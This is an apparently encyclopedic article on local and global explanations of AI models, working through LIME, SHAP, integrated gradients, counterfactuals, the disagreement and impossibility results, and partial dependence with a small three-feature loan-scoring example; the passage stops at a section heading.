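# Global and local explanations of AI models, and models that explain themselves

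## What local and global explanations are

An explanation of an AI model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model refused a particular loan application or labelled a particular photograph "car". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all the inputs it will receive in use, such as which qualities of a loan applicant raise or lower the score, and by how much. The study of both is called explainable AI, or XAI. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the field's central idea to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason in a formal language people could read. It adds that the subject became more important in 2018, when the European Union's data protection regulation began requiring companies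 to make automated decisions comprehensible to the people affected.

### Models as functions

For most purposes in this field, a model is a function that takes a list of features and returns an output. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) treats a model only as such a function. A feature is one quality of the input that the model can use, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel in an image. The output may be a score, a probability or a label.

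In machine learning, people formulate a task and collect examples with the right answers, and a learning algorithm then searches for the rule that performs best. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) points out that this rule can be very elaborate, especially with many features, because the effect of one feature may depend on the values of others.

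Anyone with a copy of such a model can look at every number in it, but this does little to help them understand it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, observes that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can grasp why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Modern language models have hundreds of billions of such numbers, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a contrasting case from outside AI, a standard model of epidemics that consists of a few differential equations with two adjustable rates. Anyone who understands the equations understands every epidemic the model can produce. An overall account of that kind is often impossible for a complex deep network, so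 a readable explanation has to leave something out.

### A loan model with three features

A very small model is enough to show how much depends on what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 40 + 30I − 20D + 20S(2I − 1)

where I is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, D is 1 for an applicant in debt, and S is 1 for an applicant who is self-employed. The three features are independent, and each is as often 0 as 1, so the eight possible kinds of applicant are equally common. A score of 60 or more brings approval.

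| Income | In debt | Score if not self-employed | Score if self-employed | Effect of self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 70 (approved) | 90 (approved) | +20 |
| High | Yes | 50 (refused) | 70 (approved) | +20 |
| Low | No | 40 (refused) | 20 (refused) | −20 |
| Low | Yes | 20 (refused) | 0 (refused) | −20 |

The mean of the eight scores is 45. In the last term of the formula, 2I − 1 equals 1 at high income and −1 at low income, so self-employment adds 20 points for high earners and subtracts 20 for low earners.

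Self-employment changes any single applicant's score by 20 points, up or down depending on income. Across all applicants the gains and losses cancel, so the self-employed and everyone else both average 45. Self-employment changes the approval decision only for high earners in debt. These are all correct answers to whether self-employment matters, but they cover different sets of cases or different outputs. An explanation that doesn't specify which can easily mislead.

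### Formal definitions

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, build on the LIME paper to give a definition that covers both kinds of explanation. Let f be the model, A a set of inputs, and T a candidate explanation, which is itself a small model that turns inputs into outputs. Two quantities describe T:

- L(T, f, A) is the error of T, meaning how badly its outputs match those of f on the inputs in A.
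- Ω(T) is the complexity of T, for instance the number of its rules or of its non-zero weights.

T counts as an explanation of f on A if its error is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error any candidate achieves and its complexity is below a ceiling κ. The explanation is global if A is the whole region where people intend to use the model. It is a local explanation of the output at one input x* if A contains only the inputs within distance r of x*.

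The lender refuses the applicant who has a high income and debts and is not self-employed, with a score of 50. If the distance between two applicants is the number of features on which they differ, and r is 1, the rule 40 + 30I − 20D + 20S gives the right score for this applicant and for the three others who differ in one feature. The rule is simple, exact for these four applicants, and supports useful statements, such as that clearing the debt would raise the score to 70. But it gives every self-employed low earner 40 points too many. One of those applicants differs from the original in only two features, so the rule fails at r = 2.

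If the same sort of rule, a constant plus one weight per feature, has to cover all eight applicants, the one with the smallest squared error is 30 + 50I − 20D, which leaves out self-employment. This rule is wrong by exactly 10 points for everyone, and it gives the refused applicant 60, which would mean approval. It still satisfies the definition of a global explanation, because the error condition only requires T to come close to the best candidate, and no other rule of this sort does better. A global explanation of this kind is hard to interpret unless its error is reported with it.

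Ribeiro and colleagues warned that an explanation that is faithful to a model near one input is not necessarily faithful everywhere, since features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but they thought it would be hard to find one for a complex model that people could still understand.

The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) defines a global explanation as one that describes the mechanism for the entire data distribution. Such an explanation depends on both the model and how common each kind of case is in the population. If nine applicants in ten had a high income, self-employment would add 16 points on average instead of none, even though the formula was the same.

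### Groups of cases

An explanation can also cover a group of applicants, rather than one applicant or all of them. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) treats local and global as the ends of a spectrum, which in biology correspond to the individual and the population, with explanations of subpopulations in between. *VINE* (2019), which presents a visualisation tool, calls these "regional explanations" and argues for them on the grounds that global explanations give up accuracy for simplicity, while local ones don't show how far they generalise. A data scientist could hardly debug a model, for example, by explaining ten random records out of 100,000.

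In the loan model, the score is 70 − 20D + 20S for high earners and 40 − 20D − 20S for low earners. Each of these rules is as simple as the ones above, and together they reproduce all eight scores. But when nobody can read a model's formula, it is hard to discover that the applicants should be divided by income.

Whether to call such explanations local or global is partly a matter of taste. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) treats an explanation for a cohort of patients as global if the cohort is seen as a population of its own, and as local if the explanation is seen as a collection of single explanations. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) uses the label "semi-local" for a different kind of method, which explains an output by comparison with a reference input. The user may choose different reference inputs for different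 questions. For example, the refused applicant's 50 looks mildly good against the average of 45 but bad against an approved applicant's 70.

### Disagreements over the labels

Researchers use the two words inconsistently. In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) compared ten classification schemes and found that four of the six methods that appeared in more than one had received conflicting labels. Most schemes class LIME as local, but one classes it as both local and global. The labels differ because LIME explains one prediction at a time, but its inventors also proposed showing users a representative selection of explained predictions as a picture of the whole model. Søgaard would settle such cases by asking whether a method has to fit something to a representative sample of data, which makes it global, or can run on a single input, which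 makes it local. By this criterion, LIME is local even when many of its explanations are combined.

Some work on neural networks uses "local" and "global" differently, which can cause confusion. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount, a "local" attribution. It calls the gradient multiplied by the feature's actual value a "global" one. In its example, a person has two investments, x₁ and x₂, and their capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, so the global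 attribution ranks the first investment higher.

The distinction between what would change the output and what contributed to it is useful, but it differs from the distinction between one case and all cases. For neural networks in general, both quantities describe the model at a particular input, so both would count as local explanations under the definitions of Fossemò and colleagues. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) adopts the gradient-based usage, as do Yeh and colleagues, who warn readers that it differs from that of other papers.

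### Readable models and explanations after the fact

There are two established ways to get a local or global explanation. One is to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms, so that the model is its own explanation. The lender's formula is an example. The other, called post-hoc explanation, is to train whatever model performs best and then apply a separate method to explain it. LIME works this way, as do methods based on Shapley values, which divide an output among the features.

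*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) says the two camps have incompatible beliefs. Advocates of readable models believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that anything else is too risky for important decisions. Their opponents believe that explaining a finished black-box model is difficult but possible. They also consider it more practical, because most companies use powerful off-the-shelf models and lack the expertise to build readable ones that perform competitively.

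Madsen and colleagues criticize both positions. A post-hoc method has no control over the model, so nothing guarantees that its explanation is true. Designs meant to be readable often make only one component readable. For example, attention, a mechanism in many language networks, assigns visible weights, and for a time researchers read those weights as the importance of each word. But in the older networks where this practice began, the weights applied to the output of an unreadable component that had already mixed the words together. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, sensibly conclude that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other.

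### Faithful and plausible explanations

Such a check should establish whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what really drove the output. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many papers conflated the two. Sun (2026) keeps the distinction in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach a goal such as making a better decision.

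The lender might tell applicants, "Our model looks at your income and your debts." This explanation is highly plausible, since it sounds like ordinary banking, and it agrees with the averages. But it is unfaithful because it leaves out self-employment, which moves every score by 20 points. "Being self-employed counted against you because your income is low" sounds odder, but it is faithful for the applicants it applies to.

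The stakes can be much higher than a loan. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

They argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it by looking would already understand the model. They also argue that an explanation isn't shown to be faithful by helping people perform better, and give the hypothetical example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when meaningful words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, although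 the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Researchers have to test faithfulness against the model's behaviour or its internal workings instead.

They also urge the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so a search for inputs where the two differ will always find some. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. For example, the one-weight-per-feature rules for the loan model are exact in one neighbourhood and off by 40 points in another.

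### Language models and self-explanations

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model that produces text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every piece that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model first learns to predict the next piece in an enormous body of writing, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A lender could describe an applicant to an LLM in a paragraph and ask for a score. The lender would have no short formula to consult, and the features would be whatever qualities of the paragraph influenced the score.

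The lender could also ask the model to explain itself. A self-explanation is a generative model's statement, in ordinary language, about what drove its own output or outputs. It is local if it is about one applicant and global if it is about what drives the model's scores in general. Madsen and colleagues listed models that produce both a prediction and an explanation as one of three emerging alternatives to readable models and post-hoc methods.

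The order of answer and explanation matters. In Sun's notation, x is the input, y is the answer and z is the explanation. A model that explains afterwards draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). A model that explains first draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the explanation can influence the answer. Neither formula requires z to be a true report of how the model arrived at y. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a true report is unlikely, because the same process generates both the explanation and the answer, with no separate information about how that process works. The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs, although 5 to 15 per cent of them are highly misleading.

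## Methods that explain a single prediction

A self-explanation comes from the same model as the output it explains. In older local methods, a separate program produces the explanation by running the model on altered inputs or computing how fast its output responds to small changes in the input. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients produce attributions, which give each feature a score for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different output. All four are simple enough to work out by hand for the refused loan applicant, who has a high income and debts, is not self-employed, and scores 50.

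### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to explain any model without access to its internals. It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, to the area around a single input:

1. Describe the input as a list of components that are each present (1) or absent (0). For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
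2. Make many altered copies z by removing random components, and run the model f on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Find the linear formula g, with at most K non-zero weights, that minimises the sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

The limit K keeps the explanation short. LIME chooses the K components with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

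Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure alone could not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

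For the loan applicant, let 1 mean that a feature keeps the applicant's value and 0 that it switches to the other value. There are only eight combinations, so LIME can use them all. With ordinary straight-line distance, D² is the number of switched features, and each further switch multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor. The result depends heavily on that factor:

| Factor per switched feature | High income | In debt | Not self-employed |
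|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | +30 | −20 | −20 |
| 1/3 | +40 | −20 | −10 |
| 1 (no fall-off) | +50 | −20 | 0 |

The top row matches the rule that is exact for this applicant's nearest neighbours, and the bottom row matches the best single rule for all eight kinds of applicant. So σ controls how local or global the explanation is. With a factor of 1/3 and a limit of two weights, LIME would leave out employment status, even though becoming self-employed would get this applicant the loan.

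Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no linear surrogate is faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. The choice of components can also rule out the true explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no selection of patches can explain why.

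### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the features are the players and the output is the payout. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and noting how much the expected score moves at each step. The size of a move can depend on what is already known, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average move over all possible orders:

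φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of features that doesn't include i, |C| is the size of that set, and v(C) is the expected output when only the features in C are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i.

Before anyone knows anything about the applicant, the expected score is the mean of 45. High income raises it to 70, debt lowers it to 60, and not being self-employed lowers it to 50. But if employment status comes first, it makes no difference, because its effects on high and low earners cancel out. The six orders therefore fall into two groups:

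| | High income | In debt | Not self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income revealed before employment status (three orders) | +25 | −10 | −10 |
| Employment status revealed before income (three orders) | +15 | −10 | 0 |
| Average: the Shapley value | +20 | −10 | −5 |

The values add up to 5, the difference between this applicant's 50 and the mean.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies these values to model predictions. They considered every method that explains an output as a constant plus one score per feature, a class that includes LIME. Only Shapley values, they showed, have all three of the following properties:

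- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

LIME sets its weights heuristically and can violate local accuracy. For instance, with a factor of 1/3, its fitted formula gives the loan applicant 52.5 instead of 50.

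Computing exact Shapley values is slow, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, more than a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by sampling subsets and fitting a linear formula, as LIME does. In place of LIME's closeness weights, it gives a subset that keeps k features the weight (n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]. With these weights, the regression gives Shapley values. Subsets that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features count most, because they isolate the effect of a single feature.

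### Gradients and integrated gradients

A program can compute a neural network's gradient directly. If the features in the loan formula could take fractional values, the gradient for the applicant would be +30 for income, −20 for debt and +20 for self-employment.

The gradient can miss an important feature if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

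IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the levelled-off example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. It averages ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the right answer of 1.

For the loan applicant, the baseline can be the point halfway between the two values of each feature, where the formula gives 45. The gradient for self-employment rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 20 at the applicant, averaging 10. The applicant's value is half a unit below the baseline, so the attribution is −5. Income gets +20 and debt −10, the same as the Shapley values.

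The two methods can give different results. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give the first number all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They argued that integrated gradients were the natural choice among methods that follow a path from baseline to input, but other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

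In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough, and the user can check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in neural networks. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer needed had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, and this led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

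### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Someone with an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a case for an input x, a program searches for a nearby x′ whose output is close to a target y′, by minimising

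λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. This distance favours solutions that change only a few features.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search produced fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The weighted distance gave sensible answers that did not change the grade average. For both Black students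 in their examples, the answer included changing their race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race.

The loan applicant has two counterfactuals that each change a single feature. Clearing the debt would raise the score to 70, and so would becoming self-employed. Wachter and colleagues deliberately omitted real-world cause and effect from their method, so neither counterfactual accounts for side effects. If the applicant became self-employed and lost the high income as a result, the score would be 0.

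### Why attributions and counterfactuals differ

Clearing the debt and becoming self-employed would each add 20 points, but the Shapley values are −10 for debt and −5 for employment status. Half of all applicants are in debt, so comparing this applicant with the average captures only half of the 20-point effect. The same is true of employment status when income is already known. In the other three orders, where employment status comes before income, it contributes nothing, which halves its Shapley value again. Income has the largest Shapley value, +20, but the applicant can't gain anything by changing it.

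An attribution divides the difference between an output and a baseline among the input features, while a counterfactual describes how the output would change if this particular input were changed. The two coincide in special cases, but a refused applicant who reads the Shapley values as advice would wrongly conclude that debt is twice as serious an obstacle as employment status.

### Baselines and unrealistic inputs

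The same applicant can receive very different attributions from different baselines. For the following three, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 45 | +20 | −10 | −5 |
| Low income, no debt, not self-employed | 40 | +30 | −20 | 0 |
| High income, no debt, self-employed | 90 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

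All three rows are correct, but each explains the gap between the applicant's prediction and that of a different baseline. The second row's baseline is the all-zero input, a common default. Employment status scores zero in that row because the applicant and the baseline have the same status, even though changing the applicant's status would reverse the decision.

When features are correlated, it is unclear what it means for one of them to be unknown. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging the model's output over cases that share the known features, then offered a simpler approximation that draws the unknown features independently. Suppose a model returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. If both are 10 and each averages 0 across the data, independent draws give x₁ the whole 10, while averaging over matching cases gives each feature 5, even though the model ignores x₂.

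Drawing feature values independently, on the other hand, means running the model on inputs that could never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may have little to do with its outputs for real people. LIME's altered copies have the same weakness.

This weakness also makes deliberate deception possible. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a model that discriminates against real people but gets innocent-looking explanations from both methods. The attack works because the altered inputs look different from real ones, so the model can behave differently on them. *SHLIME* (2025), one proposed defence, combines the two methods to try to make the bias easier to detect. A clean LIME or SHAP report on an uncooperative company's model is therefore not proof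 of fairness.

### Unstable explanations

LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to this uncertainty. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) illustrated it with explanations computed from 100 and from 2,000 copies. It also developed a Bayesian version of the methods, whose explanations were 53 per cent more stable on average.

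*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared this randomness with the effect of sorting a feature's values into bands instead of using the exact values, a routine choice in preparing data. Banding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 per cent of cases. But in one condition, as many as 94 per cent of cases kept the same class and had a large change in their SHAP scores. With five or more bands, banding changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME on identical data did. The SHAP result is at least partly due to banding itself, which changes the input that SHAP has to explain. The LIME result is more worrying, because a user who runs LIME only once can't tell a real difference from noise.

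Explanations also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared such pairs of models across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the three features with the largest SHAP scores differed. Repeated runs on the same model gave identical scores, so the differences came from the models. SHAP may be describing each model correctly, but treating either explanation as a fact about the world, such as what makes borrowers default, would be a mistake.

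Rankings of correlated features are especially unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that when two such features have equal effects, their order in a SHAP ranking flips close to half the time. Changing how SHAP handles unknown features didn't help.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They were concerned about whether the methods picked out the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but didn't expect the numbers to match, because different methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against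 the refusal.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features in the two explanations. The team then applied six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, to models trained on four datasets.

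For a neural network trained on criminal-justice data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 for large patches, but the correlation for single pixels was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

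On the tabular data, some of the disagreement was between two groups of methods. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures how changing an input would change the output, while the second measures how much the input contributed to it, a difference also seen in the investment example. For the loan applicant, self-employment has a gradient of +20 but an integrated gradient of 0 with the all-zero baseline.

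Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86 per cent of the responses about how they resolve such conflicts, they either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

### The impossibility theorem

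Relying on one preferred attribution method is risky even if it has good mathematical properties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from an attribution how a model behaves near an input, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate terms for each feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's term were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

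The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes nearby values that lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition, but linear models don't.

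Suppose the user wants to tell models of one kind, such as those that rise at this input, from models of another kind, such as those that fall. Specificity is the probability of recognising a model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising one of the second, both in the worst case. The theorem says that for any rule based only on the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

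which is no better than tossing a coin.

A complete attribution method can give a feature the same score whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the model's output. Consider two models with one feature, x, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A returns x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet raising x slightly from the input would increase A's output and reduce B's. If the method is also linear, the argument extends to models with many features.

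This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to the loan model, whose features take only two values each. Attributions might be more reliable on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

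They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. In one of their examples, a method that makes few assumptions about the model takes roughly 20,000 runs to check whether the model is sensitive to any of ten features, with a 90 per cent chance of detection and no false alarms. A more specific question may take far fewer runs, and the loan applicant's question about clearing the debt takes only one.

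*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that no set of separate scores for individual features can represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Local scores that depend on everyone else

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue that SHAP's explanations aren't truly local. SHAP fills in unknown features with values from the whole dataset, so a change in how the model treats distant cases can alter the explanation of the one being explained.

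They demonstrated this with three simulated groups of patients. In one version of the data, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for every patient. In the other, a different formula applied to group C. They then explained the prediction for a patient in the middle of group A, where the model behaved identically in both versions. SHAP's score for X₂ changed from positive to negative, while LIME's explanation stayed much the same. The result held for both trained networks and the exact formulas, so training did not cause it.

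Changing only the population can have a similar effect. If nine in ten loan applicants had a high income, the mean score would be 65, and the refused applicant's Shapley values would be +4 for income, −10 for debt and −9 for employment status, instead of +20, −10 and −5. The formula, the applicant and the 20-point gain from either change would stay the same.

VARSHAP keeps the Shapley averaging but replaces the expected output with the variance of the output under small random changes around the input. A feature is important if fixing its value makes the output vary less. In tests on three datasets with eight variants of VARSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME, the best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for the better version of Kernel SHAP and more than 5.5 for every version of LIME. VARSHAP led because it did better on measures of stability and simplicity, while Kernel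 SHAP ranked higher on several measures of faithfulness. Because variance has no direction, an applicant can't tell from VARSHAP's scores whether a feature helped or hurt.

### Replies and current practice

Defenders of attribution say that many of these failures come from using a method for the wrong question. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions should depend on the baseline, and object only when researchers don't report the baseline they used or present their result as the only possible one. By the same reasoning, an explanation of why someone's score differs from the average should change when the average changes.

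They also think most reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities. Before concluding that two methods really conflict, they would check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline, and treat unknown features the same way, and that neither has a large sampling error.

This is a good answer to much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, but it doesn't help people who misread the scores, including experts. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. SHAP values near zero don't generally support that inference.

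For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP, which quickly computes exact Shapley values for models made of many decision trees. They suggest filling in unknown features independently of the known ones by default, and discussing the alternative when features are closely related. Computing the values exactly removes sampling error, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

Other researchers compare several methods or test them on known cases. *XALIGN* (2026) displays TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME together so that users can see where they disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them. But methods that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong, and LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on unrealistic inputs. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods more directly by running them on models whose behaviour is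 known in advance. All of the methods did well on simple weighted sums. When two features cancelled each other out, gradient methods could give both a score of zero, while a sampling version of Shapley values was among the best performers.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to interactions and correlations between features, and divides the inputs into regions where these matter less. When the loan applicants are divided by income, the mean score among high earners is 70, and the refused applicant's Shapley values are −10 for debt and −10 for employment status. The two obstacles now have equal values, which is consistent with the equal gains from removing them.

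## Methods that explain a model's behaviour overall

Dividing the loan applicants by income made the model easy to describe only because its formula is readable. Global methods look for overall patterns in models that people can't read. They take the model and a sample of the inputs it receives in use, and return a curve or a score for each feature, or a small model that imitates the original. Some also need the correct answers for the sample, because they measure how much a feature adds to the model's accuracy.

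### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001, and Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls it the most popular approach to the problem. To compute it:

1. Choose a feature and a value for it.
2. Give every case in the sample that value, and leave the other features as they are.
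3. Run the model on all the altered cases and average the outputs.
4. Repeat for other values and plot the averages as a curve.

In the loan model each feature has only two values, so each curve has only two points:

| Feature | Mean score if nobody has it | Mean score if everybody has it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 20 | 70 | +50 |
| In debt | 55 | 35 | −20 |
| Self-employed | 45 | 45 | 0 |

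The differences match the weights in 30 + 50I − 20D, the best rule with one weight per feature. Like that rule, partial dependence shows no effect of self-employment.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs when one feature becomes uninformative. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which are models made of many decision trees, but it works for any model. A program measures the model's error on the sample, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and measures the error again. The importance of the feature is the increase:

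importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where Y is the right answer, L is the error of a prediction, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features.

Suppose we treat the loan model's own scores as the right answers. The error before shuffling is then zero, so a feature's importance is the mean squared change in score after shuffling. Shuffling a feature changes its value for half of the applicants on average. Changing debt moves the score by 20 points. The square of that is 400, and half of 400 gives an importance of 200. Changing self-employment also moves the score by 20 points, up or down, so its importance is also 200. Changing income moves the score by 30 points for applicants who are not self-employed and 70 for those who are. The squares, 900 and 4,900, average 2,900, and half of that gives income an importance of 1,450.

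### Why the two methods disagree about self-employment

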